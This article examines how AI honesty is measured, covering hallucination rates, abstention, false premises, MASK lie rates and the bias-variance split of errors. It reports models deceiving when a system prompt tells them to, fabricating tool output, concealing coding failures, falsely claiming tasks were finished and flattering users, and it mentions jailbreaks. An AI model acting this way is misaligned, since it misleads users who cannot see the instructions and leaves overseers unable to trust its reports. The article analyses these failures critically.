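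The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience leaves out the questions a model got right and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November. On the estimates above, the rate for Mythos 5.1 would be 20.5 out of 22.5, or about 91%. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic ran the public part of the test itself and Artificial Analysis used a newer version. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that when OpenAI's latest models don't know the answer, they abstain considerably more often than Mythos 5.1, though they still guess more often than not.

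A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it cannot answer. If it knows 90% of the answers, it is wrong on 5.9% of all questions. This is one reason OpenAI can also report very low figures. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI says the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. OpenAI tests for factual errors partly on conversations in which users had flagged one, and these are closer to hard cases than ordinary traffic is. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement gave scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any setting for how long the model reasons. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card does not always explain the tests properly. If the hallucination figure is also a best result, users on other settings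 may see more errors.

The models that recall facts best are not the best at abstaining. At release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

The way hallucination is measured could explain part of this. Suppose an older model cannot answer 40 of 100 questions. It abstains on 20 of them and guesses wrongly on the other 20, so its hallucination rate is 50%. A newer model learns the answers to 20 of the 40, including 15 on which the older model abstained. If its responses to the other questions stay the same, it now abstains on 5 and guesses wrongly on 15. Its hallucination rate has risen to 75%, even though it gives fewer wrong answers and is no more likely to guess on the questions it still cannot answer. To find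 out whether abstention has got worse, testers would have to compare the two models on questions that neither can answer.

This can't fully explain the change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The newer model gave more wrong answers in total, so at least some of them must be on questions that Mythos 5 had declined or answered correctly.

### Missing files and false premises

Models have become much better at admitting some kinds of ignorance. If a user asks for a summary of an attached report and attaches nothing, the model only has to detect that the report is missing. Detecting that a question rests on a false assumption is harder. A user might ask which year a village's first doctor won the Nobel Prize when the doctor never won one, and that question looks just like one that has an answer.

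*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online transcription of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, has results for both easy and hard cases. Some prompts ask the model to use a tool it doesn't have. Earlier models often made up the tool's output, as though they had run a program or searched a database, while Mythos Preview usually explained that it lacked the tool.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
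|---|---|---|---|
| Honest when a tool is missing | 26.0% | 84.8% | 2.8 |
| Honest about a false premise | 76.0% | 80.0% | 0.2 |
| Correct on SimpleQA Verified | about 46% | 70.2% | 1.0 |
| Correct on 100Q-Hard | about 41% | 60.1% | 0.8 |

The last two rows test factual knowledge. From one model to the next, accuracy on hard facts rose substantially and honesty about missing tools rose even more, but honesty about false premises barely changed. Opus 4.6, the earlier model, already scored much higher on false premises than on missing tools, but the difference in improvement remains when measured in log-odds, which adjust for the starting scores.

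*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a smaller study, found something similar in four older or smaller models: GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4-mini. The models correctly declined most of the time when a prompt left out necessary information, scoring between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1, and did slightly worse when it contained fabricated evidence (0.78 to 0.90). They did worst on questions with an impossible premise, which lowered their overall stability score on questions at the boundary of their knowledge to between 0.66 and 0.77. That score gives more weight to the harder versions of the questions.

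These results update Zhou and colleagues' finding more than they overturn it. The models of 2023 rarely declined a prompt just because it was hard. Newer models do decline when the prompt itself shows that something is missing, but the AA-Omniscience results suggest that they still usually guess when the prompt looks complete and the gap is in their own knowledge. Neither source separates the effect of honesty training from the effects of other changes, and Mythos Preview was a far more capable model than Opus 4.6.

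### Asserting what the model believes to be false

Knowing more does not keep a model from lying, because a lie requires the model to have a belief to contradict. Anthropic tests each new model on the public version of MASK, which has 904 prompts and measures whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure.

| Model, in order of release | Did not contradict its own belief |
|---|---|
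| Opus 4.6 | 90.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 95.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 91% |
| Opus 5 | 95% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% |

Mythos 5.1 contradicted its own stated belief on about 136 of the 904 prompts (15%), compared with about 81 (9%) for Mythos 5 and 45 (5%) for Opus 5. The margin of error is a little over two percentage points, so chance does not plausibly explain Mythos 5.1's lower honesty. The scores show no steady trend across models. Honesty under pressure improved with Mythos Preview, fell back to near the level of Opus 4.6 with Mythos 5, recovered with Opus 5, and then fell to its lowest point with Mythos 5.1.

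Anthropic attributes the latest drop to system prompts with instructions to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 followed these instructions partly because it judged the claims to be low in harm.

This can be defended as role play when the user knows the claims are false, as when a screenwriter wants a speech for a character obsessed with Denver airport. Refusing that request would be unhelpful. But the person who writes a system prompt is often not the person who reads the answer. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about the pyramids has no way of knowing that the company told it to say that aliens built them. A model that considers only how harmful the false claim is will miss this difference. It would also need to consider who is going to believe the answer, which more factual training would not teach it to do.

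Mythos 5.1 was, however, somewhat more honest than earlier models in Anthropic's automated audit, in which two AI investigators each put a model through about 2,100 scenarios. It was less likely to misreport the contents of a file or a user's message, to flatter users, or to claim to have finished a task when it hadn't. Nobody instructs the model to mislead in these scenarios, so Mythos 5.1 seems to deceive less than earlier models on its own initiative but more when instructed to.

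A comparison of Opus 5 and Fable 5 also shows that a model that lies less does not necessarily guess less. Opus 5 did better on MASK than Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 hallucinates more than Fable 5. A developer choosing the more honest of the two would have to decide whether lying or hallucination matters more.

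OpenAI also tests deception separately from factual error. Its tests for GPT-6 Astra include one on deception in coding work and another in which the model's search tool is broken, so it must either admit the problem or invent results. This kind of honesty may not have kept improving. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report in The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failures in its coding work twice as often as a comparison model in OpenAI's tests. Owen cautions that the headline does not name the comparison model, so this is a reason for concern about GPT-6.2 Astra but not a measured decline from GPT-6 Astra.

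### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A user who doubts an answer can ask again. If the model names a different doctor each time, the user learns that it doesn't know. If it gives the same wrong name every time, asking again only makes the error more convincing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They split it into two parts,

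error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, a tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one try to the next. The model's "incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are random.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Two models each choose A on 40% of tries. The first picks B on the other 60%, and the second picks B, C and D on 20% each. One way to calculate bias and variance uses the share of tries that went to each option. Bias² is the sum of the squared gaps between those shares and the ideal ones (100% for A and 0% for the rest), and variance is the sum of share × (1 − share).

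| Share of tries (A, B, C, D) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 60% |

The two models are wrong equally often, so an ordinary test would give them the same score. But if someone asked each model the question many times and took its most common answer, only the second model's would be right.

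In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues applied the split to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, which were current at the time. The tests covered difficult science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Long reasoning often means a question is hard, but *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that the result held even after allowing for difficulty. It was strongest when a model spontaneously reasoned for longer than usual for that problem. Setting a larger reasoning budget made errors only slightly more consistent.

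Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less. Larger models were still more accurate overall, so the finding is only about how consistent their remaining errors were.

If a model's wrong answers to hard questions vary, a developer could have it answer each question several times and abstain when the answers conflict. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers reduces the inconsistent part of the error, although they note that this may be impractical for agents, since some actions can't be undone. The method doesn't help with consistent errors, which make up a larger share of the remaining error on easy questions as models grow. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception from its training text would probably repeat it every time.

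The experiment did not compare models before and after safety training, and its method works only where there is a definite right answer. The method can't determine whether a lie the model was instructed to tell is a consistent failure until someone specifies what the model should have written.

### Honesty compared with refusal

Of the three behaviours, abstention looks most like the sceptics' account of refusal. Gains have been largest when the prompt itself shows that something is missing, and smallest when a question seems ordinary but has a false premise. Mythos 5.1 nearly always guesses when it lacks the answer. Unlike with refusal, however, developers have had an incentive to make abstention worse, because many major leaderboards award points for lucky guesses while none awards points for answering harmful requests. Slow progress on abstention may therefore be weaker evidence of what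 training can achieve than the persistence of jailbreaks is.

Accuracy on difficult factual questions rose a great deal between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which doesn't fit the view that gains are limited to easy cases. Even in the models that Zhou and colleagues studied, accuracy had improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones. But most of this improvement comes from models knowing more, so it is poor evidence about safety training.

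Successive Claude models improved on both lying and refusal, but later releases partly or wholly reversed those gains. The two reversals may be connected. The model that will write a hoax because a system prompt asks for it also more often answers harmful requests when a user gives them a respectable framing, and Anthropic found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. All three behaviours could come from a greater willingness to go along with the context it is given. Nobody has tested that explanation, and across many models, truthfulness and strictness in refusing have almost no statistical relationship.

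The honesty results also have no equivalent of an attack-strength curve. MASK applies a fixed set of pressures, like a static attack, so it can't show whether making a model lie now takes more effort. Repeating each prompt would be a simple start. If Mythos 5.1 always lies on 15% of the prompts and never on the others, ten tries at each would still find lies on 15%. If every prompt instead has a 15% chance of drawing a lie, ten tries would find at least one lie on about 80% of them. The first result would give a developer a short list of hard cases to study, while the second would show that the weakness is spread across the whole test.
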